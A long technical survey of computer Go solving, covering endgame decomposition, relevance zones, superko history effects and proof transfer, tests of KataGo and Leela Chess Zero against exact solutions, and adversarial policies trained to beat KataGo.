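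A variant called Hotstrat+ did slightly better than either in most of the tests, although it has no known bound. It counts a threat as urgent for as long as the opponent would have to answer it. For Black, this raises the urgency of Y from 3 to 10, so Hotstrat+ finds the right first move when X and Y are on the board. When there are two copies of X, it still makes a mistake for White by starting in X, which gives up three points.

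Whether an error of a few points matters depends on the goal. In Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems, White's margin is half a point, so losing one point reverses the result. A player who is 20 points ahead can make the same mistake and still win. The bound limits the loss in points but does not determine who wins a close game.

Müller and Li leave open whether real endgames behave like their random sums. They expect that in complicated positions, where a program can only estimate the value of each region, the error from combining the regions may be smaller than the errors in the local estimates. If so, such programs would improve more by analyzing each region better than by choosing among regions better.

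## Local solutions when the region has no firm border

The endgames in the last two sections took place in regions with firm borders. For most of a real game, enemy stones surround a group loosely or on one side only, and the players have to judge whether it will live while the fighting can still spread. Life-and-death problems isolate this question. One player tries to save at least one of a set of crucial stones, and the other tries to capture them all. Safe enemy stones completely surround the group in an enclosed problem but leave gaps in an open one, so in open problems the closure condition is in doubt from the first move.

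### A strong solver that whole-game programs could not use

Around 2000, the best solver for enclosed problems was Thomas Wolf's GoTools. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, report that it could solve problems at the level of an amateur 5-dan, a rank they consider roughly equal to the lowest professional one. It also found an error in a published dictionary of problems. According to Brock University's *Latest News*, a later program based on GoTools found errors in a book of 500 problems. Not every GoTools answer is a proof, because some settings, described in *Optimizing GoTools' Search Heuristics using Genetic Algorithms*, make the program faster but less accurate.

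Complete Go programs were far weaker. Martin Müller beat Many Faces of Go, a leading program, after letting it start with 29 extra stones on the board. Such programs needed good life-and-death judgments, because a mistake about one group can ruin the evaluation of the whole position. But GoTools worked only if the group was completely enclosed and the area had at most 13 empty points. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that these restrictions made GoTools of little use to programs that play entire games.

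The contrast is confounded because whole-game programs of the time had no reliable way to evaluate positions in general, so a better life-and-death solver would not have made them strong by itself. Tests on open problems are more direct evidence. Cazenave's *Generalized Widening* tested several search methods on 50 such problems, taken from games that computers had played against each other or against people. With ten seconds per problem, the best method solved 27. It ran out of time on all but one of the others, since a player in an open problem can easily have twenty possible moves.

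### What an open border adds

In a 1996 paper, Wolf discussed the difficulties of extending GoTools to open positions. Niu and Müller later built a solver for a closely related question, whether the territory inside a partly open area is safe, and described it in *An Open Boundary Safety-of-Territory Solver for the Game of Go*.

A group with an open border may escape through a gap or connect to a living group outside. Its outer stones may also have liberties outside the area, and a single extra liberty can decide which side captures the other first. Threats elsewhere may decide a ko. Kishimoto and Müller give an example in which White needs one outside threat to win a ko. A solver that splits the area in two and searches each half separately misses a threat that Black has in the other half, and wrongly finds that Black needs outside help instead.

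Niu and Müller tested the effect of outside liberties on 60 open problems. Their solver proved that Black's territory was not safe in any of them when White moved first. They then made a second version of each problem by adding liberties outside the area, and the solver proved that the territory was safe in all 60. A program that looked only inside the area could not tell the two versions apart.

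To deal with this, the solver first searches as if there were no outside liberties. If the area is safe even then, the solver can stop. Otherwise, it searches again with the actual outside liberties. White can fill these one at a time, and repeating the search after each move shows when Black has to respond. Asking whether an area is safe with exactly two outside liberties, rather than whether it is safe in general, is another case of restating a question to close it, because the answer depends on less of the rest of the board.

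The restatement is incomplete because the solver does not consider possible connections to other groups, so it may classify an area as unsafe even though the stones around it could connect to safety. The solver also uses rules of thumb to divide the board into areas, and it skips any area with more than 15 empty points or too many gaps in its border.

Even so, it proves many more points safe than solvers that need complete walls. At the end of 100 games between human players, it proved an average of 202 of the board's 361 points safe, compared with 137 for Niu and Müller's earlier solver. Eighty moves before the end, it still proved 42 points safe, which is only about an eighth of the board, but the older methods proved almost none.

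### Why a hand-drawn region can make a proof worthless

Other solvers avoid the open-border problem by having a person mark the region to search. Kishimoto and Müller's program for making one eye takes this region and the safe stones around it as input, and both players must move inside the region or pass. The program searches every legal move there, which guarantees a correct answer for enclosed positions, but it does not check whether the person drew the region correctly.

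A proof that a group lives must include a reply to every attacking move. If the region leaves out an attacking move that works, the proof lacks a branch and the group may be dead. If the region leaves out the defender's only escape, the solver may prove that a living group is dead. In both cases every step of the search can be correct, but the proof is valid only for a game in which nobody may play outside the region.

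Leaving out moves by only one player does less harm, as with Müller and Gasser's bounds. If a group lives even when the solver ignores some of its owner's moves, it also lives when the owner can play them.

Drawing a generous region is safer but slows the search, because each extra point can add a possible move at many turns. The right size is also hard to guess. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a problem from a two-volume book by the Go master Cho Chikun. Black has only three stones and can make two eyes in a narrow area, but the paper finds that a hand-drawn region would still need to include some space well away from those stones.

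### Deriving the border from the proof

A relevance zone is a set of board points where a proved win holds regardless of which stones lie outside the set. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, developed a search that finds these zones. The program determines which points mattered after it has found a solution, so nobody has to mark a region in advance.

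One example uses a seven-by-seven board. White is trying to live, and Black moves first. If Black plays at D1, White replies at E2, which creates two eyes, at F2 and G1. White's stones now pass Benson's test, so they are safe whatever Black does. The zone for this finished position consists of those stones and the two eyes.

The program then returns to Black's move at D1, which lies outside the zone and so did no more to stop White than a pass would have. The same reply at E2 therefore defeats every other Black move outside the zone, and the program does not need to search them. That leaves the three points inside the zone that were empty when Black moved: E2, F2 and G1. G1 is illegal, because a black stone there would have no liberties. If Black plays at E2, White lives by playing at D1, and White also has a winning reply to F2. Searching only D1, E2 and F2 thus proves that White lives against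 every legal Black move.

Each of the three lines ends with its own zone, and the zone for the starting position combines all three. In a longer problem, the program works backward from the finished positions, building a zone at each step. When the defender is to move, one winning move is enough, so the program takes the zone of the position after that move and adds the point where the defender plays. When the attacker is to move, every attack needs an answer, so the program merges the zones from all the attacks it had to search.

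Merging is not always enough, because a capture can depend on a point outside the zone. In another example, four white stones have two liberties, one inside the merged zone and one just outside it. White wins in the position the program searched, but the zone is supposed to guarantee a win in any position with the same stones inside it. In one such position, Black already has a stone on the outside liberty and can capture the four white stones immediately by playing on the inside one. The program fixes this by adding the outside liberty to the zone.

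Shih and colleagues give three conditions that a zone must meet for the winning strategy to work in every position that matches it:

- Any move that the attacker can make inside the zone must also have been legal in the original position, and must have the same effect on the zone.
- No attacking move outside the zone may change anything inside it.
- The defender's winning move must still be legal and have the same effect on the zone.

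If the zone meets the conditions, a proof by induction shows that the defender wins every matching position by repeating the original strategy. If it doesn't, the program enlarges the zone until it does. In the worst case the zone covers the whole board, which saves no work but is still correct. This enlargement is never necessary in the board game Hex, because it has no captures or forbidden moves.

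A proof for a hand-drawn region assumes that the region is closed, whereas a program that uses a relevance zone proves closure as part of its result. Anyone using that result elsewhere only needs to check that the stones inside the zone match and that the same player is to move.

The guarantee is limited because the program derives zones only for wins by the player trying to live and counts a group as alive only if it passes Benson's test. It therefore leaves out groups that survive through ko or through *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. It also does not account for superko, which could make one of the defender's repeated moves illegal.

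### From 11 solved problems to 83

Shih and colleagues tested the method on 106 full-board problems from Cho's book, with five minutes for each. They compared it with Tsumego Explorer, an earlier solver by Kishimoto and Müller that needs a hand-drawn region. They also tried two neural networks to guide the search. One came from ELF OpenGo, a program trained to win whole games. They trained the other to make groups live in as few moves as possible, since shorter solutions are easier to prove.

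| Method | Problems solved, of 106 |
|---|---:|
| Tsumego Explorer, hand-drawn region | 11 |
| ELF OpenGo network, no zones | 0 |
| ELF OpenGo network, with zones | 36 |
| Fast-living network, no zones | 6 |
| Fast-living network, with zones | 68 |
| Fast-living network, with zones and a table of stored patterns | 83 |

The zones account for most of the improvement, since the fast-living network solved only six problems without them. The figures compare how many problems each method could prove in five minutes, not how often its answers were right. The problems were also somewhat favorable. Shih and colleagues chose ones that did not require ko or seki, and they added stones to meet the requirements of Tsumego Explorer and ELF OpenGo.

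The last row comes from *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (Shih, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The program stores each proved zone together with the stones inside it. When the search reaches a new position that contains a stored pattern, the program marks the position as solved without searching further. Only about 2 percent of lookups find a match, but each match can remove a large branch of the search. On average, the number of positions searched fell to about a quarter. The program can reuse a proved zone because it stores an exact description of where the proof applies.

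The 2025 study examines seven of the 83 solved problems in detail. In Problem 2, the zone extended beyond the part of the board shown in Cho's book. A reader who assumed that the problem ended at the edge of the diagram would have drawn a region too small for the solver's proof.

However, a large zone can include unnecessary points. Problem 1, the one with three black stones, also had a surprisingly large zone. Shih and colleagues found that this was because the solver kept threatening some white stones that it could have captured later. Better moves would have given a smaller zone.

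Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, measured how much smaller zones can get. Their program solves a position, then tries to solve it again with the zone kept inside its previous border and one chosen point excluded. It repeats this until five attempts in a row fail. On 10,000 positions from a seven-by-seven board, the average zone shrank from 26.5 points to 22.8. In one position, the first zone covered the whole board, while the final one covered only the area around one corner. The original zones were all correct, so an oversized zone adds time and limits reuse but does not invalidate the proof, whereas a hand-drawn region that is too small can invalidate it.

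### A group that lives with too little territory

Even when both an answer and its zone are proved, the answer can still be wrong for the game. In Problem 3 of the 2025 study, Black must play and live. Cho's book gives A as the correct first move and B as a failure. The solver without the pattern table chose A, and the faster solver with the table chose B. Black also lives after B, but sacrifices two stones and lives in a smaller area.

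Both moves achieve the solver's assigned goal of making any of the crucial stones safe. The proof for B is correct, and nothing outside the zone can overturn it. But the solver's goal does not match the player's, because points decide a game of Go and B gives up points that A would have kept. The book's instruction to "live" did not mention points because human players generally want as much territory as possible as well as survival.

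An answer that differs from the book's does not always indicate this kind of failure. In Problem 4, the book again gives only one correct first move, and the solver found a second that also works. Shih and colleagues regard the second move as a useful discovery that the book had missed. The solver had a proof for its answer in both problems, so to tell the cases apart, someone had to compare the resulting positions and know what players want from them.

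Niu and Müller give their solver two possible goals. The first requires only that the stones around an area survive, while the second also requires that the territory inside be safe. In one example, Black can save the stones by making two eyes, but if Black tries to hold all of the territory, White can either form a seki or threaten to kill the whole group through a ko.

To fix Problem 3, Shih and colleagues suggest telling the solver which stones must survive or how much territory the group must keep, which would bring the local goal closer to the real one. But no fixed local goal will suit every game, since a player who is far ahead or has an urgent move elsewhere may accept less territory. So the right local goal depends on the rest of the board, even if the solution for any given goal does not.

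### A learned program that plays elsewhere

Whole-game programs can have the opposite difficulty, because they try to win the whole game when a person wants the answer to a local problem. *Asking KataGo to solve tsumego* (2022), a thread on a Go forum, describes how KataGo, given a life-and-death problem in one corner of an otherwise empty board, often recommends a move in another corner. That may well be the best move on the board, but it does not answer the user's question.

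The user then built three full-board positions around one problem, in which Black has to kill a white group. In the first, Black could win the game only by killing the group, and KataGo quickly found how. In the second, Black was winning anyway, and in the third, Black would still be behind after killing the group. In both, KataGo had trouble finding the key move and preferred one that captured three stones but left White a chance to live.

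When Black is already winning, the smaller capture may be good enough, so KataGo's choice is not necessarily a mistake. The choice is harder to defend when Black is behind, because the user judged that killing the group was still the best option. One problem tested on an old version of KataGo cannot show how common this behavior is. But it does show that a program may play a wrong move in a full-board test either because it cannot solve the local problem or because the solution makes too little difference to the game.

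Another user suggested restricting KataGo's moves to a rectangle around the stones for the first 20 moves. A larger network then soon found the right move, but one the same size as the first user's still did not, which suggests that part of the difficulty was in the local problem itself. The restriction keeps KataGo on the intended problem, but the rectangle is another hand-drawn region, and the analysis again leaves out any escape or threat outside it.

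## Proofs that depend on what happened earlier in the game

A relevance zone guarantees that stones outside it cannot overturn a proof, but earlier moves still can. Under positional superko, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, a move can be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another that leads to the same board. A stored result is therefore safe to reuse only if the closure condition holds across move histories as well as across the board.

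### One position with two winners

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so solvers keep their results in a transposition table and look up positions they have already solved. Decomposition search could do this safely because its regions contained no ko, so earlier moves did not affect which moves were legal.

*A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004) gives a small example in which a stored result becomes false. The game has four positions. The first player starts at A and can move to B or C. The only move from B is to D, from D to C, and from C to D. No position may occur twice, and a player with no legal move loses.

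If the first player goes straight to C, the second player moves to D. The first player would then have to return to C, which is illegal, so the second player wins. If the first player goes to B instead, the second player has to move to D and the first player moves to C. Now the second player would have to return to D, which is illegal, so the first player wins. In both cases, the game reaches C with the second player to move, but a different player wins each time.

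Suppose a program searches the direct route first and stores C as a win for the second player. When it reaches C again through B and D, it retrieves that result and wrongly concludes that the first player loses either way, when the first player wins by starting with B. This is the graph-history interaction problem, which Palay identified in 1983.

The same thing happens in Go. Kishimoto and Müller (2005), in *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search*, describe two boards that the players can turn into each other by playing at A8. If board 1 arises first, White plays at A8 and wins, because superko stops Black from reversing the move. If board 2 arises first, Black plays at A8 to produce board 1, and White cannot reverse the move. Their solver had stored board 1 as a win for White, which was wrong after the second sequence. White could have avoided the repetition in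 both sequences with a better earlier move, but Kishimoto and Müller know of no general way for a solver to find such a move first.

Checking only the final answers can miss these errors. In their 2004 tests on Go problems, Kishimoto and Müller compared solvers that ignored history with solvers that checked it. The checks exposed 190 flawed table entries with one search method and 4,174 with another. The solvers that ignored history still named the correct winner in every problem they solved, but five of their proofs were invalid.

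### The cost of safe reuse

The simplest remedy is to reuse a result only if the entire history is the same. This is safe but leaves little to reuse. On the 4×4 board, it made an early Go solver's search more than 1,000 times larger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in chess, where castling rights and earlier repetitions can affect the result. A program that merged only positions matching in all such respects avoided less than 0.2 percent of its neural-network evaluations and ran more than 8 percent slower because of the extra bookkeeping.

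According to *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, by van der Werf and Winands, most Go programmers ignore the history and accept rare errors. Their solver, MIGOS II, uses rules under which less of the history matters. It applies only basic ko, and a repeated position ends the game with a score instead of being illegal. This lets the program store the few relevant facts with each position, such as whose turn it is and whether a ko ban is in force.

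Kishimoto and Müller's solver keeps the superko rule, and when it reaches a solved position by a different route, it replays the stored winning moves to see whether they still work. This takes much less computation than a new search because the winner's moves are already stored. The solver skips the replay if the original proof never involved a repetition. In 2005 tests on 134 problems, this shortcut reduced the number of replays from about 240,000 to 356, of which 156 failed. History therefore mattered to few of the stored results, but when it did, nearly half of the attempts to reuse them would have been wrong without the check.

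*Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used the replay method in the first solution of the 5×5 board under positional superko. The method's drawback is that longer proofs take longer to replay.

### Benson's test for living groups

Solvers also save work by stopping as soon as they can prove that enough stones and territory are safe. The usual tool is Benson's 1976 test, which finds stones that are unconditionally alive, meaning they stay safe even if the opponent makes unlimited moves in a row.

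To test Black's stones, a program first lists every black chain and every region, where a region is a connected area without black stones. A region may contain white stones. It is vital to a chain if all of its empty points are liberties of that chain. The program then repeats two steps until neither changes anything:

1. Discard every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Discard every region that touches a discarded chain.

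The chains that remain are unconditionally alive. For example, three black stones filling the middle column of a 3×3 board form one chain with a region on each side. Every point in the side columns touches the chain, so both regions are vital. The two columns act as two eyes because White cannot legally fill either one completely.

Superko does not weaken this argument, because Black never needs to move and the rule only takes options away from White. The argument does not cover territory, because if the players score the board as it stands, Black has to capture any White stones inside Black's area before the area counts as Black's.

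Suppose three white stones stand in the side columns, and every empty point touches both colors. Benson's analysis gives Black all nine points, enough to win with a komi of 4.5. But if Black has just passed, White can pass too and end the game before Black captures anything. Each side then has three points, the other three belong to nobody, and White wins because of the komi. Kharma and Schintke use a 3×3 position with this score as a counterexample. The direct cause is the previous pass and the scoring rule, not the ban on repetition, but a solver still cannot determine the result from the stones on the board alone.

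Superko creates another problem by making some captures illegal. A move by Black can recreate an earlier board only if White once captured a black stone on that point. The earlier board must have had a black stone there, and that stone could have disappeared only through capture.

Kharma and Schintke therefore add two conditions before their solver, Sanko, accepts territory as safe. The owner must never have lost a stone on any point of the territory, and must not have just passed. Sanko also uses a stricter definition of an eye. Benson's test requires only the empty points of a region to touch the chain, so a white stone may stand on a point that doesn't touch it. Capturing that stone would empty the point, and White could play there again. Sanko requires every point in the region to touch the chain, including those under white stones.

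### The transfer theorem

Sanko also needs a way to determine when it can reuse a proof after a different history. Kharma and Schintke proved a theorem that makes this possible without replaying the proof.

Let *T* be a proof that player *w* wins from a position after history *H*, where *H* is the set of all boards so far, including the current one. The same proof is valid after another history *H′* that leads to the same position if three conditions hold:

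1. *B_w*(*T*) ∩ *H′* = ∅. None of the boards that the winner's moves create in the proof has already occurred in the new history.
2. *X*(*T*) ⊆ *H′*. Every earlier board that made one of the loser's moves illegal in the proof has also occurred in the new history.
3. *cap_w*(*H′*) ∩ *terr*(*T*) = ∅. In the new history, the winner has never lost a stone on a point that the proof counts as the winner's safe territory.

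The first condition keeps the winner's moves legal. The proof gives only one move for each of the winner's turns, so it has no alternative if superko forbids that move.

The loser's moves do not need this protection. If the new history makes one of them illegal, the loser has one fewer option, and the winner's answers to the other moves still work. So a repeated board can invalidate a proof only if one of the winner's moves creates it.

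The second condition is needed because the loser might also gain an option. If superko ruled out a move when the solver found the proof, the proof contains no answer to that move, so the move must still be illegal after the new history. The third condition covers places where the solver stopped early because it classified territory as safe, and it carries over the requirement about lost stones.

The four-position game shows how the first two conditions work. When the game reaches C directly, the second player wins by moving to D. The other route to C has already passed through D, so the first condition correctly rejects this proof there. On that route, the first player wins at C because the earlier visit to D leaves the second player without a move. The direct route never visits D, so the second condition rejects that proof for the direct route.

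The full argument goes through the proof one move at a time. The winner's next move is still legal, and the proof already contains an answer to any legal reply by the loser. The same reasoning applies to the next position, until the game ends or reaches a position that the third condition covers.

### A check that does not grow with the proof

A large proof can create too many boards to store, so Sanko keeps a short summary. One part is a Bloom filter, a 64-bit fingerprint of the set of boards that the winner creates. The filter can wrongly report that a board is in the set, but it never misses one that is. The summary also records which stones appear on every board in the set and the smallest number of stones on any of them.

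Before reusing a proof, Sanko compares each earlier board in the current game with this summary. If any board matches the fingerprint, contains all the common stones and has at least the minimum number of stones, it may conflict with the proof, so the solver rejects the stored proof and searches again. A false alarm therefore wastes time but cannot produce a wrong result. The checking time depends on the number of earlier boards, not the size of the proof.

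Sanko treats the second condition more strictly. If a proof relied on any earlier board to rule out a move by the loser, Sanko reuses it only when the current board and the whole set of earlier boards are the same. For the third condition, Sanko compares the proof's territory with a record of where the winner has lost stones.

The solver builds these summaries as it works backward through the search. On the winner's turn, the solver takes the summary for the winning move and adds the board that the move creates. On the loser's turn, it merges the summaries for all the replies. Relevance zones grow in a similar way, but they record points on the board instead of moments in the game.

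*Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) describes a typical transposition table entry as a value, a search depth and a label that shows whether the value is exact or only a bound. The entry does not record which game tree the value belongs to, so nobody can tell from the entry alone when the value is valid.

More generally, a proof can be reused safely when it comes with a list of everything it relied on and the user can check that those things hold in the new situation. As with the points in a relevance zone, including unnecessary items only makes reuse rarer, but omitting a necessary one can make the answer wrong. Engineers similarly state the assumptions under which a component's guarantees hold. The transfer theorem is useful because it shows that most of a game's history can safely be left off the list.

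### How much the theorem helps

The program by Randall and colleagues took 5.25 hours with six processes for the 5×5 board, while Sanko took 16 minutes. Part of this twentyfold difference comes from hardware, since Sanko ran on a server and the older program ran on a four-core laptop. The programs also differ in many ways besides how they reuse proofs.

To measure the theorem's contribution, Kharma and Schintke ran Sanko on the 3×7 board with and without the ability to transfer proofs between histories. The search reached the same value both times, but took 112 million steps with transfer and 664 billion without it, about 6,000 times as many. Sanko also found the first values under positional superko for 23 other boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules.

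The theorem helps much less when the history affects almost every result. On boards with one row, play consists largely of captures and recaptures, so nearly all proofs depend on the path. One proof for the 1×12 board took 1.53 billion steps but visited only 163,000 distinct positions, an average of about 9,400 steps per position.

A common shortcut also fails on that board. Under basic ko, filling one's own single-point eye never helps, so solvers can skip such moves. Under superko, Sanko could prove Black's win on 1×12 only after Kharma and Schintke turned the shortcut off. In the proof, Black fills an eye and lets White capture three stones, which changes which positions can recur later.

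Readers cannot yet check these proofs independently of the solver. Kharma and Schintke released Sanko's code and the commands for every run, but a certificate that a separate program could verify would have to encode how each proof depends on its history, and nobody has worked out how. The evidence that the code is correct comes from tests, in which Sanko agreed with simpler reference methods in tens of thousands of comparisons. Kharma and Schintke also deliberately made Sanko accept wrong table entries. Only one of about 91,000 such faults changed a final result, so the right value for a board is weak evidence that every stored entry behind it was right.

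### Why the 4×7 board lost 16 points

In a search that took 10.6 days, Van der Werf and Winands found that Black can capture everything on the 4×7 board and win by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke found that the board is worth only 12 points to Black under positional superko.

To find the cause, they replayed the 31-move line that van der Werf and Winands had published as optimal. They found nothing wrong, because every move is legal under superko and the line still ends with Black owning the whole board. But the line includes only one reply at each of White's turns, and White may have had a better one.

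Kharma and Schintke then solved the positions along the line, working backward from the end. Black wins the whole board from the position after move 26, but not from the position after move 25. In the published line, White then plays A2 and loses everything. If White plays G2 instead, Black can win by only three points. Black must therefore leave the published line earlier to get the full 12 points.

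After G2, Black's natural attack leads to a ko, in which White captures a stone at A1. Black cannot recapture, because that would recreate an earlier board position. Playing anywhere else would leave Black's own group one move from capture, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends with White's group still on the board.

Under the rules MIGOS II uses, a pass lifts the ko ban, and two passes right after a ko capture do not end the game. Black can pass, recapture and go on to take White's whole group. Kharma and Schintke proved that Black wins all 28 points in that continuation. The two solvers' values differ because their rules differ on what a pass does and when the game ends, not because of a search error in either one.

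A researcher who checked several other boards and found no difference might reasonably have assumed that the old value for 4×7 would carry over too. Kharma and Schintke solved 13 of the larger boards for which van der Werf and Winands had already found an exact value, and the two values agree on 12 of them, including 4×6 and 5×6. The only known differences are on 4×7 and 2×2.

Sanko's summaries omit the rules, which is fine because the rules stay the same throughout a search. The rules matter when someone quotes the value elsewhere. The claim "The 4×7 board is worth 28 points" is closed only if it includes the rules for ko, passing and the end of the game.

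## A superhuman Go program against exact solutions and hostile opponents

The solvers in the last four sections proved their answers, so the question was whether an answer still held when the rest of the board, the earlier moves or the rules changed. KataGo does not prove its answers, and it can misjudge a position even in isolation. Comparing its answers with an exact solver's on solved endgames measures how often this happens, and so tests local correctness, the first of the four conditions.

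### How Husna and Müller tested KataGo

Husna and Müller asked KataGo for one move in each test position and counted the move as correct if it was among the known optimal moves. They used four sets of positions:

- The 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book in their original form.
- The 22 modified versions, with walls that the solver can prove safe.
- 126 positions from perfect games. The solver played out nine of the modified problems, and the positions along the way became tests.
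- 371 positions from simplified versions of the 29-region problem, with some of the regions turned into settled territory.

They set the komi so that White wins every position by half a point with perfect play.

They compared two of KataGo's neural networks. The strong one was among the highest rated in October 2022. The weak one is much smaller and had less training, and its rating is more than 6,000 points lower on a scale where a gap of 400 means about ten wins for every loss. They ran each network without search and with searches of 100 to 102,400 visits. Without search, KataGo plays the move with the highest probability. A visit is one pass down the search tree, which normally evaluates one new position. KataGo's choices vary from run to run, so each figure is an average of five runs.

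| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Strong, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| Simplified 29-region problem | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

Training mattered more than search on the hard problems. Even with 102,400 visits, the weak network scored only about 60 percent on the original and modified sets, roughly what the strong network scored without search.

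The two larger sets are easier, probably because many of their positions have several winning moves and because fewer points remain unsettled as a game goes on. Husna also sorted the positions by size and found that the strong network with 100 visits made no mistakes in small endgames, while the weak network without search could fail with only three unsettled points.

KataGo then played White against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions. It kept the win in 109 (90.8 percent), whereas the solver won all 120 as White. Husna and Müller report that KataGo used 500 visits in these games, while Husna's thesis reports 100 for the same result. KataGo won every game from 333 of the simplified positions.

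The drop from 98.3 percent of moves to 90.8 percent of games is about what we would expect if each game had six critical moves and errors were independent. But many of the 120 starting positions lie along the same few lines of play, so one hard position could account for several of the 11 losses.

Some errors did not change who won. In one of the simplified positions, KataGo never found the best move for Black, however long it searched, but Black was losing anyway. In one such game, KataGo lost as Black by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

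### When more search made the move worse

The weak network generally improved as Husna and Müller increased the search. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

The modified 29-region problem, which has four winning moves, shows how this can happen. KataGo chose one of them after a small search but switched to C5, a losing move, after a much longer one. It estimated a high chance of winning for winning and losing moves alike. The search ranks moves largely by averaging the network's evaluations, so if those evaluations are nearly the same for won and lost positions, the ranking depends on small differences that have little to do with the true result. Husna and Müller suggest that in several endgames, KataGo found a correct move largely by chance.

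In one of the original problems, only K1 wins for White. KataGo's network gave K1 a probability of 10 percent and gave three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 percent, according to Haque and colleagues. A search of 200,000 visits never settled on K1, and after about 25,600 visits nearly all the search went into a single losing move. KataGo put White's chances of winning below 40 percent for every move it considered, although K1 guarantees a win.

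An unlimited search would correct these estimates by following every line to its end, but these endgames are too long for that. KataGo's search therefore stops before the end and relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

### Winning moves and best moves

Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo found the move with the best incentive, the one that most improves the position as a whole. They used only positions where one incentive was at least as great as all the others. In 125 perfect-game positions, the strong network with 100 visits found an optimal result 97.6 percent of the time but a best-incentive move only 85.0 percent of the time. In 345 of the simplified positions, the figures were 100 and 73.8 percent.

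Husna and Müller think that KataGo's training teaches it to find any win, but not to distinguish small differences between winning moves. They add that their experiments were not detailed enough to explain the gap. The gap is harmless if the goal is to win the position on the board.

The difference between a best-incentive move and another winning move matters more for conclusions about other positions. A best-incentive move remains at least as good as its current rivals when more independent regions are added to the board, while another winning move may work only because of what the present regions contain. KataGo's perfect score on the 345 positions is therefore weak evidence that it values the individual regions correctly.

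### Corridors with almost equal values

KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value. Husna gives a simple nine-by-nine position in which KataGo loses as White and the solver wins, and suggests that the corridors caused KataGo to misjudge the order of moves.

In the earlier calculation of chilled values, which deducts one point per move, playing in a five-point corridor loses 1/16 of a point and playing in a six-point corridor loses 1/32. The longer corridor is therefore better, but only by 1/32 of a point. In a game decided by half a point, the sum of such small differences can determine the winner. Husna and Müller conclude that the network has not learned these relative values and often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

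They also note that they had few complex positions, and especially few without a single best incentive. They suggest building harder tests by following a narrow winning line through the full 29-region problem instead of removing regions from it.

KataGo's score of 73.6 percent is evidence that it falls short of perfect play in difficult endgames, but the book's problems are unusually finely balanced, so the score is not an estimate of how often KataGo errs in ordinary ones. In a set of 22 problems, each one is also worth 4.5 percentage points. Newer networks may do better.

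### Leela Chess Zero on solved chess endings

Chess allows a much larger test because captures leave fewer pieces on the board. Researchers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in databases called tablebases. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same principles as KataGo. The test covered the three- and four-piece endings in which a player can make a mistake.

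Across about 20.7 million positions, the strong network made 47,586 mistakes without search. With a search of 400 simulations (equivalent to visits), it made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made no mistakes with search in the three-piece endings.

In chess, too, a small search sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one pawn ending, the network alone chose the winning move, but the search chose a drawing move until it had run about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the network was wrong and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct it. Deeper search eventually found the right move in every case Haque and colleagues examined. The Go puzzles provide no similar evidence that deeper search is enough, probably because their lines are longer and their margins smaller.

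The chess results also suggest a weakness that average scores hide. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves needed to reach the result, and in several endings the network made more errors in groups with fewer positions. They had not yet counted how often each kind of position appeared in training, but one would expect this pattern if a network learns common situations better than rare ones.

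### An opponent trained to find weaknesses

The exact solver plays perfectly, but it isn't a hostile opponent, because it chooses moves for their value in the game regardless of how likely KataGo is to answer them badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to choose moves that KataGo is likely to answer badly.

The new program, called the adversary, is trained much as KataGo was, except that it plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from its own moves. When its search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it uses KataGo's network to predict the move. It starts against early versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as it begins to win. The adversary must be able to run KataGo's network, but it has no access to the network's internal values.

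The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary took one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. Under the scoring rules in use, territory with enemy stones still in it did not count. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo's network had predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but KataGo lost by about 86.

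Haque and colleagues describe this as a programming oversight with an easy fix. Wang and colleagues, responding to a similar suggestion, say that they had turned off the options that make KataGo pass its turn as a human would, and that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on.

A hard-coded rule blocked the attack by preventing KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside its own territory that Benson's algorithm had proved safe. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games of a new test.

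But the rule created a new weakness in seki standoffs. In one position, two empty points remain in a corner, and whoever plays on one of them lets the opponent take the other and capture. KataGo without the rule passes and wins by 8.5 points, but with the rule it has to play on one of the points and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up such positions consistently, although it lost to KataGo without the rule.

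In terms of the four conditions, the local answers were right, since every group that Benson's test classified as safe here was safe. The combination rule built on the test was unsound because it assumed that playing outside proven territory is never worse than passing, and in a seki it is.

### Chains that form a loop

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the version of KataGo with the passing rule. It won by capturing large chains that form a closed loop, and the attack worked just as well with the passing rule switched off. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans.

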